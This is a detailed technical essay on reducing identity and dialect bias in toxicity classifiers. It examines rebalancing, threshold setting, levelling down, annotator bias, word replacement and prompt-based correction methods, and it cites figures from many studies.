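*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) contains an even more extreme example. It uses the answers of 56 older language models to 2,000 questions about whether a comment is toxic. Half of the comments mention Black people and half mention white people. One model, OPT-66B, flagged the two halves at rates only 0.2 percentage points apart, but its accuracy was 29.5%. Since 29.4% of the comments were toxic, it had probably flagged nearly all of them.

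A safer rule is to set a limit on lost accuracy in advance, such as 2 points, and choose the version with the smallest gap within that limit. In *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, Shen and colleagues did something similar, choosing settings that reduced bias while keeping accuracy as close as possible to the best they could get. *Fair Enough* proposes comparing methods by the area under the curve of accuracy against fairness, which avoids choosing a version. That makes sense for a research paper, but a website still has to choose one model to run.

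### How tuning changes the ranking

In *fairlib*, Shen and colleagues reran several methods with more thorough tuning, which provides a useful check on published comparisons. The table compares their results on the biographies with those Han and colleagues had reported in *Balancing out Bias*. The distance is measured from 100% accuracy and a gap of zero, so lower is better.

| Treatment | Accuracy and gap, earlier | Distance, earlier | Accuracy and gap, *fairlib* | Distance, *fairlib* |
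|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3%, 16.0 | 23.9 | 82.3%, 14.9 | 23.2 |
| Resampling to equal opportunity | 79.4%, 9.7 | 22.8 | 83.8%, 9.5 | 18.7 |
| Adversarial training | 81.1%, 12.7 | 22.8 | 81.7%, 9.3 | 20.5 |
| Adversarial training, several adversaries | 81.1%, 12.6 | 22.7 | 81.9%, 9.4 | 20.4 |
| INLP | 70.5%, 6.7 | 30.3 | 82.3%, 11.4 | 21.0 |

In the earlier results, INLP was much worse than no treatment, and the other three methods were nearly tied. In *fairlib*, INLP was close to the adversarial methods and resampling was clearly ahead. But on the tweets labelled happy or sad, resampling did slightly worse than both kinds of adversarial training.

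Shen and colleagues credit better tuning and model selection for the improvements in INLP and adversarial training. They describe the resampling results as similar to the original ones, but accuracy on the biographies was 4.4 points higher, so something besides tuning may have changed there.

These reruns are a reason to distrust papers that tune a new method carefully but copy older figures for the methods they compare it with. Idrissi and colleagues avoided this by giving every method the same number of trials. That still doesn't suit every method equally well, because some are more sensitive to their settings than others. On Civil Comments, the five best combinations of settings for oversampling toxic comments had worst-group accuracies from 52.6% to 68.3%. For oversampling to equal cells, they ranged only from 71.4% to 72.0%. A developer who can do only a few runs is therefore less likely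 to get a poor result by oversampling to equal cells.

Trying more combinations of settings also tends to raise the best score by chance. Suppose 50 combinations are equally good, and chance gives their measured scores a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 50 scores will be about 4.5 points too high on average, while the highest of five will be about 2.3 points too high. Researchers who tune and report results on the same comments will therefore favour whichever method they tried most often. Reporting results on a separate test set prevents this.

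### Setting the threshold again

Rebalancing changes what a score means. For example, making all four cells equal in the version of Civil Comments that Idrissi and colleagues used raises most scores. If the model fits the data well, a comment that would have scored 0.50 without rebalancing scores about 0.84 if it mentions an identity and 0.92 if it doesn't.

Thresholds of 0.84 for comments that mention an identity and 0.92 for the rest would restore the old model's decisions exactly, including their bias. A single threshold of about 0.89 keeps the benefit of rebalancing. Comments that mention an identity then need more evidence of toxicity to be flagged than before, and other comments need a little less. To choose the threshold, a developer needs validation comments with the website's real mix of toxic and harmless text. One option is to flag as many comments as the old model did, which also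 makes the two models' error rates comparable.

Moving a threshold can't fix every change in the scores. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset. One of the models used weights, each capped at 50, to make the combinations of identity and label count equally. The table shows how the scores of harmless comments changed.

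| Harmless comments about | Average score, untreated | Average score, weighted | Above 0.9, untreated | Above 0.9, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| white people | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.5% | 10.4% |
| Muslims | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| gay or lesbian people | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.0% | 6.4% |

The average scores fell, but more comments received very high scores. A website that deletes only comments scoring above 0.9 would delete more harmless comments about all three groups after the treatment. The counts are small, since 6.4% appears to be six of 94 comments.

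Surana also tried temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by the same number. The best number was 1 for each model, so the scores did not change. Setting a separate threshold for each identity did little for the untreated model. The excess error rate fell from 19.9 to 19.7 percentage points for comments about white people and rose from 9.3 to 11.2 for comments about Muslims. Surana did not report results with separate thresholds for the weighted model.

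Other research is more favorable to separate thresholds. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) report in *ABCFair*, a comparison of fairness methods, that Cruz and Hardt found no change to the data or the training that gave a better trade-off than choosing a threshold for each group on a good ordinary classifier. Surana's thresholds may not have been a fair test, because they were chosen to equalize overall error rates, not false positive rates, and were based on few validation comments per group.

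Some websites have moderators review the comments the model is least certain about. When Surana set aside the least certain 30%, the untreated model's error rate on the rest fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. With group DRO, the error rate rose as more comments were set aside. Such a website should test the treated model together with its review procedure.

### Small groups and chance

Surana's test set had 20,000 comments, but only 129 were about gay or lesbian people and 83 about Jewish people. The held-out Wikipedia comments include only about 74 harmless ones with the word "gay", so if a model's true false positive rate on such comments is 30%, the measured rate will often fall anywhere from 20% to 40%.

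Comparing two models on the same comments reduces this uncertainty, because a difficult comment affects both. Surana drew 1,000 random samples from the test comments and compared the models on each sample. This accounts for chance in the choice of test comments but not for differences between training runs, which can be as large as the differences between methods. Idrissi and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.0 points between runs, depending on the method.

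Small groups can also limit which settings are usable. Surana had to reduce group DRO's step size from 0.01 to 0.001, and comments that named no group then kept 83% of the group weight. The group DRO results therefore come from a model that gave little extra weight to the groups it was supposed to help.

### Why accuracy falls on a skewed test set

Take an ambiguous Wikipedia comment that contains "gay". Suppose its other words are twice as likely in toxic text as in harmless text. By Bayes' theorem,

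odds of toxic = odds before reading the other words × 2

In the original data, 57.4% of comments with "gay" are toxic, so the odds start at 0.574/0.426, or 1.35. Doubling those odds gives 2.69, a probability of 73%. In the balanced data, the share is 9.6%, so the odds start at 0.106 and double to 0.212, a probability of 17.5%. At a threshold of 0.5, the untreated model flags the comment and the balanced model doesn't.

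In a test set with the original skew, about 73 of 100 such comments are toxic, so the untreated model classifies about 73 correctly and the balanced model about 27. In a test set without the skew, only 17 or 18 would be toxic, so the balanced model would classify 82 or 83 correctly and the untreated model 17 or 18. Both models use the other words equally well and differ only in the rate of toxicity they learned for comments containing "gay".

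The two models disagree about every comment whose other words are between 0.74 and 9.4 times as likely in toxic text as in harmless text. Outside that range, the other words are strong enough evidence for both models to give the same answer.

A developer can calculate the largest loss this explanation can account for. Comments with "gay" make up 0.54% of the Wikipedia collection, so changing the decisions on them can't lower overall accuracy by more than 0.54 percentage points. If balancing that term lowers accuracy by 2 points, most of the loss has another cause. In the version of Civil Comments above, 40% of the comments mention an identity, so a change of mix could explain a much larger loss.

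Changing the mix lowers the log-odds of every comment with "gay" by the same amount, about 2.5, without changing their order. Surana's ranking results look much like this. Weighting left the subgroup AUCs unchanged, so the model was no better at telling toxic from harmless comments about the same group. For comments about women, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.880 to 0.940 because harmless comments moved below more of the toxic background comments. The BNSP AUC fell from 0.954 to 0.852 because toxic comments about women moved down too. Overall AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.926.

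Whether the loss matters depends on the comments the website receives. If the skew in the training data came mostly from the way researchers collected it, the ordinary test set makes the balanced model look worse than it would be in use. If people on the site mostly use "gay" as an insult, many of the 73 toxic comments are real abuse that the balanced model would let through. Labelling a random sample of recent comments that contain the term would show which case is closer to the truth.

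### Telling a change of mix from real damage

Balancing can also make a model worse in ways that would show up on any test set, and an evaluator can check for each of them.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| A different mix of labels | Put the old mix back into the scores, or weight the test comments |
| Discarded texts | Train an untreated model on a random sample of the same size |
| Noisy added texts | Add the same number of unrelated texts, and have people label a sample of the new ones |
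| Wrong labels on swapped copies | Read a sample of the copies, and retrain without the toxic ones |
| Missed abuse about a group | Compare the group's false negative rates at the same overall false positive rate |
| Levelling down | Report every group's error rates before and after |

To restore the old mix, the evaluator can add 2.5 to the log-odds of every comment with "gay". If accuracy on the ordinary test set then returns to the untreated model's level, the change of mix explains the loss. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep the scores and weight each test comment as Zhang and colleagues would have in training, using 2.12 for a harmless comment with "gay" and 0.17 for a toxic one. This imitates a test set without the skew. Any loss that remains after either correction needs a different explanation.

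The biography results allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost by discarding data. When the target was equal cells, downsampling lowered accuracy by about 16 points in Han and colleagues' experiments, while weighting, which keeps every biography, lowered it by about 8. So about half of the loss from downsampling probably came from having only 5,000 biographies left. The estimate is rough because networks can respond differently to weights and to sampling.

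Wrong labels are harder to isolate as a cause, because retraining without the toxic copies also leaves out the correctly labelled ones. Reading a few hundred copies takes longer but gives a clearer answer. To explain missed abuse, it also helps to read the toxic comments on which the old and new models disagree, as Garg and colleagues did.

### Levelling down

A treatment can close a gap by helping the group the model serves badly or by harming the group it serves well. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the second *levelling down*. They are mainly concerned with cases where harming one group makes the numbers equal without helping the other.

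Garg and colleagues' blind model did this when it began to flag "Some people are straight" and went on flagging "Some people are gay".

Common fairness measures can rank a model as fairer even when it performs worse for every group. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) compares two imaginary models. The first has a true positive rate of 50% for its worst-served group and 60% for its best-served group, and the second has rates of 65% and 95%. The second is better for both groups, but a measure based on the ratio of the two rates ranks the first as fairer. With many combinations of groups, overall accuracy may not reveal the harm either, because most examples belong to neither the best-served nor the worst-served combination.

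Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose *minimum rate constraints*, which require every group's results to reach an acceptable level. A website could, for example, cap every group's false positive rate at 10% and false negative rate at 25%. Flagging more harmless comments about straight people would not help the website meet those limits.

Some losses to the better-served group come with gains for the worse-served group, so they aren't levelling down. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight methods, including weighting, on 44 tasks with tables of data about people, such as predicting income. The disadvantaged group usually gained, but the advantaged group lost. Depending on the method, the true positive rate rose strongly for the disadvantaged group in 22% to 88% of tasks and fell strongly for the advantaged group in 25% to 63%. When the researchers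 applied the best existing method only to the disadvantaged group, that group gained without a loss to the other, and overall performance stayed about the same. The overall share of favourable decisions rose slightly, by 0.01 on average. In moderation, the equivalent would be to publish a few more comments about gay people without deleting more about straight people, but no one has shown that this works as well for text.

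### Does balancing have to cost accuracy?

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) make the strongest theoretical argument that fairness doesn't have to reduce accuracy. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, they prove that there are always ideal distributions of data for which the same classifier is both as fair and as accurate as possible. A trade-off can appear when someone measures that classifier's accuracy on biased data. *How to be fair?* (2024) likewise calls the trade-off false, because researchers measure both fairness and accuracy on a dataset they believe to be biased. These arguments fit the calculation for "gay", but they don't show that a website's comments follow the ideal distribution.

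Defrance and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset of 856 students, labelled with both people's guesses about how each student would do at school and the actual results. They trained models on the guesses. Making the models fairer lowered their accuracy when measured against the guesses but raised it when measured against the actual results. A test like this is hard to repeat for comments because every toxicity label is somebody's judgement, and there is no actual result to compare it with.

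Better tuning can also reduce the loss of accuracy. In *fairlib*, resampling raised accuracy on the biographies even though the test set kept its skew, a gain that the calculation for "gay" would not predict. The other seven methods were all within 0.6 points of the untreated model's accuracy. This is evidence that a loss can be avoided, but other teams lost accuracy by resampling the same biographies, so a typical developer may still lose some.

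There is also evidence that rebalancing reduces accuracy. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) notes that skewed training data can sometimes help accuracy, and uses a toxicity dataset in which comments mention one of four racial groups. Based on its counts, a model that used only the group mentioned and predicted the more common label for that group would be right 53.0% of the time, compared with 51.8% for a model that always predicted the same label, a gain of about 1 percentage point. Surana's drop in AUC is more direct evidence, and is too large to be a chance result of which comments were in the test set.

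*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, explains that a trade-off is unavoidable when nothing can raise accuracy for the worst-served group, because the only way to equalize accuracy is then to lower it for the others. But it cites studies that improved accuracy and fairness together by collecting more data or correcting for bias in the data they had. For toxicity, adding correctly labelled comments has the best chance of improving both, because it gives the model new evidence about how people use words like "gay".

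## Biases that balancing does not remove

Rebalancing methods rely on correct labels. If annotators mark harmless tweets in African American English as toxic, those wrong labels stay in the data even after a developer makes the toxic share equal across dialects.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 tweets in African American English and 1,000 in other English, and 100 in each half are toxic. The first half also includes 150 harmless tweets that use "ass" in an everyday way, as in "I saw his ass yesterday", and annotators label 100 of these as toxic. All the other labels are right. The share labeled toxic is then 20% in the first half and 10% in the second. Weights that bring both to the overall 15% multiply each toxic label in African American English by 0.75 and each non-toxic one by 1.06. The 150 harmless tweets now count as 75 toxic and 53 non-toxic, so the share labeled toxic among them falls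 only from 67% to 59%. A model that can't tell these tweets apart will still flag them all at a threshold of 0.5. The weights also make the 100 tweets in that dialect that really are toxic count for a quarter less.

### How dialect affects the labels

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. They used a statistical model to estimate, from each tweet's words, how likely it was to be in African American English or in "white-aligned" English. The probability of African American English correlated with the label "offensive" in the first collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the second (0.35). They then trained a recurrent network on each collection and counted its errors.

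| Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Inoffensive tweets labelled "offensive" (first collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Harmless tweets labelled "abusive" (second collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The researchers also ran the networks on two other sets of tweets, one grouped by estimated dialect and the other by users' self-reported race. The difference between groups was smaller for race than for dialect. The network trained on the first collection gave "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for tweets in African American English and 18.5% for tweets in white-aligned English. For tweets by African American and white users, the averages were 20.0% and 13.5%. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found evidence of racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter collections.

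These results alone don't show that the annotators were wrong, because the tweets in one dialect might really have been more abusive. Sap and colleagues therefore asked crowd workers to judge 1,351 tweets under three conditions. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. In 42.5% of judgements of tweets in African American English, workers without extra information said the tweet could offend someone. The share was 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the prompt about race. The tweets were the same, so at least part of the skew comes from how people read them.

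The lower figures aren't necessarily right. About 75% of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. In their survey, Garg and colleagues warn that telling annotators about an author's background can also bring out the annotators' prejudices.

Error rates on a test set can't reveal this kind of bias if the same annotators labelled the test set. When a classifier flags a harmless tweet that annotators wrongly labelled toxic, the flag is counted as correct. The 46.3% above covers only tweets that the annotators labelled inoffensive, so the real rate of wrong flags may be higher.

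Sometimes a correct label depends on information that isn't in the text, such as tone of voice. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) relabelled 1,954 recordings in English and Spanish and compared two versions of a classifier trained on speech and text. The version that used only transcripts had a higher false positive rate when a recording mentioned a social group, while the version that also used the audio had a lower one. Correcting the transcripts made little difference. However, the version with audio had the lowest F1 score of the four systems tested.

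### Filtering the data or changing the labels

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested whether automatic methods could reduce dialect bias without anyone relabelling the data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the larger of the two Twitter collections, excluding spam, which left 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets.

One method, *debiased training*, trains RoBERTa together with a simple model that sees only the estimated dialect. The simple model accounts for whatever dialect can predict, which encourages RoBERTa to use other evidence, and the researchers discard it after training. The other methods keep a third of the tweets:

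- *AFLite* trains many simple classifiers and discards the tweets that they find easy to predict.
- *DataMaps* tracks RoBERTa's confidence in each tweet's label during training and sorts the tweets into easy, ambiguous and hard ones.

The table compares these methods with relabelling, which the researchers tried afterwards. The last two columns come from 12,000 unlabelled tweets by users who had reported their race.

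| Training data or method | False positive rate, African American English | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, African American authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Random third | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Ambiguous tweets | 16.0% | 6.8% | 12.2% |
| Hard tweets | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Easy tweets | 19.5% | 8.5% | 16.3% |
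| All tweets, some relabelled | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

Only the hard tweets and the relabelled data lowered the false positive rate by more than a point. Training on hard tweets barely changed the difference between authors (5.3 points instead of 5.4), while relabelling reduced it to 3.7.

The researchers gave GPT-3 four example translations and had it rewrite each African American English tweet in white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the translation of a toxic tweet to be non-toxic, they relabeled the original as non-toxic. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic tweets in that dialect, or 12%. Three of the researchers read 50 of the changed tweets and agreed with 84% of the new labels on average. At that rate, about 150 of the new labels would be wrong. A translation that tones down an insult could cause such an error. The F1 score fell from 92.3 to 91.6, but part of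 that loss may reflect biased test labels.

The comparison supports relabelling, but not very firmly. If the 12,000 tweets have the same mix of authors as the source, only about 1,100 are by African American authors, and a rate of 12% measured on that many tweets has a margin of error of about 2 points. Zhou and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and advise against using GPT-3 this way in practice, partly because its training data probably contained little African American English. They recommend hiring annotators who speak the dialect.

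Garg and colleagues partially replicated the automatic methods for their survey, and their results make the methods look even less dependable. On the same collection, every method lowered the false positive rate for tweets in African American English from 11.5% to between 5% and 8%, but training on a random third of the data also lowered it to 5.8%. On the smaller collection, debiased training raised the rate from 0.9% to 30.8%.

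### When bias moves to another word

A developer can remove a word from the training data instead of balancing its uses. In *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations*, Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma (2019) first look for words that a classifier treats as hateful on their own. They then replace each one with a more general substitute, such as its part of speech or a broader term from WordNet, a database that links words by meaning.

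One study's automatic search found few identity terms. On Twitter, it found "girl", "yall", "gotta" and "tryin", which suggests that ordinary informal spellings can become associated with abuse in the same way as the names of groups. A balancing method that uses a fixed list of identity terms would miss these words.

The researchers used a hand-written list of identity terms for the Wikipedia comments and tested a convolutional network on template sentences. The differences in pinned AUC, summed over the terms, were 2.79 without treatment and 1.70 with supplementation. Replacing each term with its part of speech reduced the sum to 1.05, and the best WordNet replacement reduced it to 1.63. Either replacement raised the AUC on the templates from 0.948 to 0.958.

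However, the researchers measured bias only on the words they had replaced. In an appendix to their survey, Garg and colleagues also checked the replacements. In a collection of racist and sexist tweets, they changed ten words, including "Muslim", "woman" and "Christian", to "being", five words, including "feminist", to "someone", and six words, including "freedom", to "state". They then fine-tuned BERTweet, a version of BERT for tweets, and measured its bias on single words with a score that is ideally 0. The score fell from 0.027 to 0 for the original words but rose from 0.002 to 0.016 for the three replacements.

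These scores are small and come from one model and one collection, but they are still a useful warning because the shift has a simple cause. A replacement word gains the labels of every text it is added to, so a rare word picks up more of the original word's association with toxicity than a common, mostly harmless one. Suppose a developer changes "gay" to "person" in the 868 Wikipedia comments that contain it, 498 of them toxic. If "person" already appears in 5,000 other comments, 8% of them toxic, its toxic share rises to 15%. If it appears in only 200 others, also 8% toxic, its toxic share rises to 48%.

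A placeholder that appears nowhere else is the extreme case. In the 2018 experiment with blindness, the placeholder alone got a toxicity score of 0.54. Garg and colleagues suggest adding new tweets that contain the replacement word. Non-toxic tweets would be easier to collect for "being" than for "Muslim", because random tweets with "being" are less likely to be toxic.

Deleting identity terms and offensive words from the data can increase bias. Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, removed a list of identity terms, slurs and swearwords from the tweets before both training and testing. The false positive rate on tweets that had contained a harmless identity term rose from 8.4% to 18.3%. The researchers suspect that other words, missing from the list, were still associated with toxicity. Similarly, balancing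 the data for a fixed list of terms often helps only slightly with terms outside the list.

### Treating several biases at once

Treating one bias can increase another. Zhou and colleagues and Chuang and colleagues both measured several false positive rates on the same Twitter collection. Zhou's group used a larger version of RoBERTa than Chuang's group did.

| Treatment | Harmless identity terms | Swearwords | African American English |
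|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou: none | 10.2% | 64.7% | 16.8% |
| Zhou: debiased training for swearwords | 14.0% | 43.7% | – |
| Chuang: none | 8.4% | 63.4% | 16.9% |
| Chuang: invariant rationalization, word lists | 3.4% | 61.1% | 19.6% |
| Chuang: invariant rationalization, dialect | 3.4% | 57.9% | 14.0% |

*Invariant rationalization* trains a program to select the words that a classifier may use. Two classifiers then predict the label from those words, and one of them also receives the tweet's category, such as its dialect. If the category improves the prediction, the selected words relate to the label differently in different categories, and the program has to choose other words.

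When the categories came from word lists, the method reduced false positives on identity terms but increased them by 2.7 points on African American English. Using dialect as the category reduced false positives on both. The averages cover only three training runs, so the 2.7-point increase is only suggestive.

Debiased training cut false positives on tweets with swearwords by a third but raised them on tweets with identity terms, and the overall F1 score fell from 92.3 to 85.6. One possible reason is that a model that can't rely on swearwords relies more on other words that predict the label, including identity terms.

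In the subset of easy tweets, harmless identity terms correlated more strongly with toxic labels than in the full data (0.08 instead of 0.04), but the model trained on that subset had a false positive rate of only 5.9% for such terms. A developer therefore can't infer a model's bias from word counts alone, even though most balancing methods correct those counts.

*Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP* (Cheng, Ge and Liu, 2022) studied interactions between groups using about 404,000 comments from Civil Comments. The method limits how far each group's error rates may differ from the overall rates during training, without changing the data. The table shows the sum of FPED and FNED for each kind of identity, apparently in percentage points.

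| Treated identity | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 66.0 | 41.2 |
| Gender | 5.5 | 47.8 | 26.5 |
| Race | 7.8 | 39.6 | 35.0 |
| Religion | 11.3 | 66.5 | 26.4 |

Treating gender bias reduced religious bias as much as treating religious bias did, so some treatments help groups they don't target. Treating religious bias slightly increased the other two biases, but changes this small could be due to chance.

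The researchers also treated all three identities together and report a total of 30.7, compared with 79.9 for treating gender alone. But they measured the joint models differently, comparing each group with others of the same kind instead of with all comments, so the difference between the totals doesn't measure the gain from joint treatment. The jointly treated model still had a higher false positive rate for comments about Black men or white men than for comments about men, Black people or white people in general.

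These experiments changed the training or the available words, so they are only indirect evidence about balancing. Iftimie and Zinn came closest to testing balancing when they tried to equalise dialects. Their attempt addressed one bias at a time and raised the false positive rate for African American English. A developer who balances one set of groups should measure the errors for other groups before and after.

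### Classifiers that work from a prompt

People who use a general language model as a toxicity classifier usually write a prompt and have no training set to balance, but the model can still treat groups differently. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) compared models on toxic and harmless texts about many groups and found accuracies from 41% to 100%, depending on the group and the model. Asking the models to reason before answering helped very little, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier was the most accurate on toxicity, at 79%. The texts differed between groups, so some groups may have had harder examples.

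Hartmann and colleagues found that all five commercial moderation services they tested missed hate speech that avoids slurs and group names, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. The services also flagged too much harmless content about LGBTQIA+, Black, Jewish and Muslim people.

Changing a prompted model's instructions does not always correct its bias. In September 2026, Wang and Song found that two of four models missed hatred of women unusually often. When they added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, the gap for women remained, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. One model also began to miss more hate speech about immigrants, whom the definition doesn't mention.

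The models' explanations suggest why the definition didn't help. One model, Hy4, missed hateful statements about women in 30 templates. In 22 of these, it described the statement as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status when the same statement was about another group. For example, it treated "women like you" as a remark about one person but "trans people like you" as an attack on a group. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answers, but they show which cases a better prompt would need to address.

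Combining several models would not remove all of these errors. All four models got the same case wrong 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Many of these cases involved abuse of individuals, which the models tended to classify as hate speech but HateCheck does not. Part of the disagreement is therefore about definitions.

A user could also balance the labelled examples in a prompt. One toxic and one harmless example for each of seven groups would take 14 examples, and 50 identity terms would take 100. There is little evidence on whether this works for toxicity. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work that adds fairness instructions or examples to prompts, but say that most debiasing methods target open stereotypes or sentiment rather than implicit hate speech. A useful test would compare balanced and unbalanced sets with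 the same number and length of examples, and report false positives and false negatives for every group.

The *PersonaHate* experiment and Matton and colleagues' balanced biographies provide somewhat better support for balancing fine-tuning data. But neither shows how much balancing would reduce unintended bias in a large model fine-tuned to detect toxicity.

### Correcting a model's answers

If a user can't fine-tune the model, the remaining option is to correct its scores. *When to Invoke* proposes a method called FairToT for implicit hate speech:

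1. Replace the group named in a sentence with a blank, then fill the blank with each group in turn.
2. Ask the model for the probability that each version is hateful.
3. Calculate a risk score from how much the probabilities vary.
4. If the risk score is at least 0.35, give the model all the versions in a second prompt and tell it to judge them alike.

In the paper's example, the model scores the same sentence at 0.88 for Black people, 0.69 for white people and 0.82 for immigrants. After correction, the scores are 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73. Ren and colleagues report smaller differences between groups on three collections of implicit hate speech.

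But the second prompt includes instructions to keep the scores within 0.02 of each other and to offset them by −0.01, 0 and +0.01 according to the order of the versions. The smaller differences therefore partly show that the model can follow these instructions, not that it scores the sentence more accurately. Averaging the three original scores would give every version 0.80 without a second prompt. Matton and colleagues averaged male and female versions of biographies in much the same way.

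The rule for when to correct a sentence also looks too strict. Half of the risk score is the variance of the scores for that sentence divided by 0.25, and the other half is the average variance for each group across sentences. In the example, the sentence's variance is about 0.006, which adds only 0.013 to the risk score. For the risk score to reach the threshold of 0.35, the average variance across sentences would have to be about 0.67, which is implausibly high for differences between probabilities. A sentence could reach the threshold through its own variance only if the model's scores for different groups were about as far apart as 0.08 and 0.92.

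Any correction that forces scores to match also assumes that a sentence means the same thing whichever group it names, which is false for "That's so gay". It also costs more, because checking seven groups takes eight queries per sentence, including one for the version with the blank. A website could save money by first checking a sample of its comments to find out which groups the model treats differently, then deciding whether to correct its scores.
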